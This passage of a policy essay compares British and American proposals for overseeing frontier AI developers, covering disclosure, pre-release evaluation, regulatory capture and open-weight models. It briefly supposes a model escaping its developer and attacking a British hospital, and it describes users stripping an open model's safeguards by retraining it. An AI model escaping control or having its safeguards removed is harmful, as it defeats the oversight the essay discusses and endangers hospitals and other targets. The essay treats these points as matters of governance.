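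Eleven days later, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about AI's growing risks. It wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that it remained highly uncertain. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the passages Burnham read to Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November, the institute did not ask for new powers. But its warning weakens the case for waiting, because a government that doubts today's safety techniques needs to learn quickly when they fail.

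Burnham set out four principles at that hearing and sent the committee a two-page letter the same day, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). Two of them concern disclosure: developers should be open about known risks and report incidents rapidly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

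These are much the same subjects as the committee's, but Burnham has so far only made requests. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he "has asked" companies to be transparent and is offering them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. At the hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked whether companies would follow the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed".

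He hopes to turn the principles into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until November, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before then.

The government also plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office mentions no matching duty for the developer of a model that carried out such an attack. It also doesn't mention the clause proposed in October that would let the government inspect AI companies.

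Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges the Prime Minister to keep that promise. Two years after the manifesto, Narayan (2026) committed ministers to very little in a September letter to Byrne, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

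### The American proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Amodei outlined his own plan for legislation in November.

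| Proposal | What companies would have to provide | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Commons committee | Models, evidence of safety before release, and incident reports | Restrict or halt deployment | Recommendations |
| UK: Burnham's principles | Known risks, incident reports, and access for independent experts | No sanction announced | A request, and a basis for G20 talks |
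| US: FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models for evaluation | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| US: MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Models for evaluation | Withhold the approval an advanced model needs before release | Proposed |
| US: SAFE AI Act | Access for government evaluators inside the company | Block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
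| US: Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, and access for outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Block risky training | Outline |

The MONITOR Act would give the government strong control over releases. But if approval is still required only for release, a company that kept its best model in-house would never need it. Under the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan, evaluators would work inside the company, where they could see such a model. The FRONTIER Act lacks binding standards, so a company might not know what would get its model blocked.

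The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This could force further disclosure, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Hugging Face, for example, could have asked a court for OpenAI's transcripts. But liability might also make companies slower to publish accounts like the one Anthropic gave in July, because victims' lawyers could use those accounts against them. This is the most convincing form of the candour argument, and legislators could reduce the problem by limiting how courts may use prompt, voluntary reports.

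Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, when developers might have released several new generations of models, though a regulator needs some of that time to hire staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weak if the agency lacked the capacity to meet its deadlines.

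If approval were required, models would instead have to wait for the agency to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least five models from 1 to 22 September 2026. Without several teams working in parallel, an evaluator that spent four weeks on each model would have built up a queue, and companies would soon have complained to Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and thinks government assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

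Any of these bills would also have to get past an administration that has steadily opposed regulating AI. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls notable given the White House's opposition. But the caucus is still small and is looking for "targeted" measures.

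### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the rules, or the officials who apply them, for its own benefit. Large AI companies could benefit from strict rules because they can absorb legal costs, testing costs and delays that would ruin a smaller competitor.

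People who take the risks seriously share some of this concern. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that people should heed Anthropic's warning but not let it be used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call in September to slow down. The four may agree because the danger is obvious to everyone close to it, or because they would all gain from keeping others out.

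The charge fits some duties better than others. A requirement to report incidents puts little burden on a small company and doesn't stop it from selling anything. The existing state laws also exempt smaller developers from most of their requirements. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict the companies with the strongest models most and could help competitors catch up. The charge is strongest against a requirement for approval before release, because an established company with friends at the agency might get a decision sooner.

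Companies can capture voluntary arrangements too. American officials discussed their unpublished framework mainly with the largest developers. In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) calls this "a clear conflict of interest". A published statute at least lets competitors and voters see what a company has won. Sacks's objection therefore supports exempting small firms and publishing the regulator's decisions more than it supports having no binding duties.

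### Developers in other countries

A British law would reach most leading developers mainly through their British offices and customers. Britain could follow the EU and apply its rules to any company that offers a model in its market. But Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, and a company might launch late there or not at all.

A duty tied to sales would not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, because it was not on sale in Britain when it launched. A law could require any company with British customers to hand over its unreleased models too, but it could not stop the US government from asking the company to withhold them.

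British politicians already worry about depending on the United States. At a July evidence session, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models. MPs on another committee warned the same month that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Narayan told the July session that Britain should secure enough of the technology it cannot make, buy from more suppliers, and build technology in selected areas that give it leverage. That plan would take years, but a new model may come out next month.

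Joint action by governments would help sooner. The British government said in April that it would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. A developer would find it harder to ignore all of these countries than one, especially if they accepted a single set of tests and made access a condition of sale.

Even a group of countries could do little about a model that an American company used only inside the United States. If such a model escaped and attacked a British hospital, British officials could demand an explanation afterwards, but only American law could have reliably required one beforehand. The bills in Congress may therefore matter more to British safety than any law Parliament passes, at least for the most dangerous internal models.

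### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them, and the developer cannot take them back. MIRI's *NTIA response* (2024), from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, adds that users may later bring out abilities nobody saw at release by finding better prompts or retraining the model. A disclosure that was accurate at release can therefore become badly out of date.

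Several duties that work for other models fail for those whose weights are published. A company can watch for misuse, report incidents and switch a model off while it runs only on the company's own servers, but after publishing the weights it may never learn that someone abroad used them to attack a bank. Most of the useful disclosure therefore has to come before release. It should include the results of tests in which experts remove the model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful tasks, because some users will do the same. Early notice would also give governments and software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find.

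The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats model releases that cannot be undone as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. It is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. Britain could ban companies from hosting or selling a model that had not passed its tests, but this would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, because a criminal could still download the model from elsewhere.

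Restricting such models also has drawbacks. Narayan told MPs in July that open-source software had let a child with a very cheap computer build useful programs, and that he wanted AI to offer the same opportunity. Independent researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission. But Burnham's fourth principle is that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", and his government has yet to explain how it would reconcile this with Narayan's aim.

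Disclosure by companies that keep their weights private can partly make up for the lack of control over companies that release theirs. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If OpenAI or Anthropic reports that a new model can break into a common type of hospital system, hospitals have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model that does the same. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so the warning time is shrinking, and a report that arrives two months late leaves much less of it.
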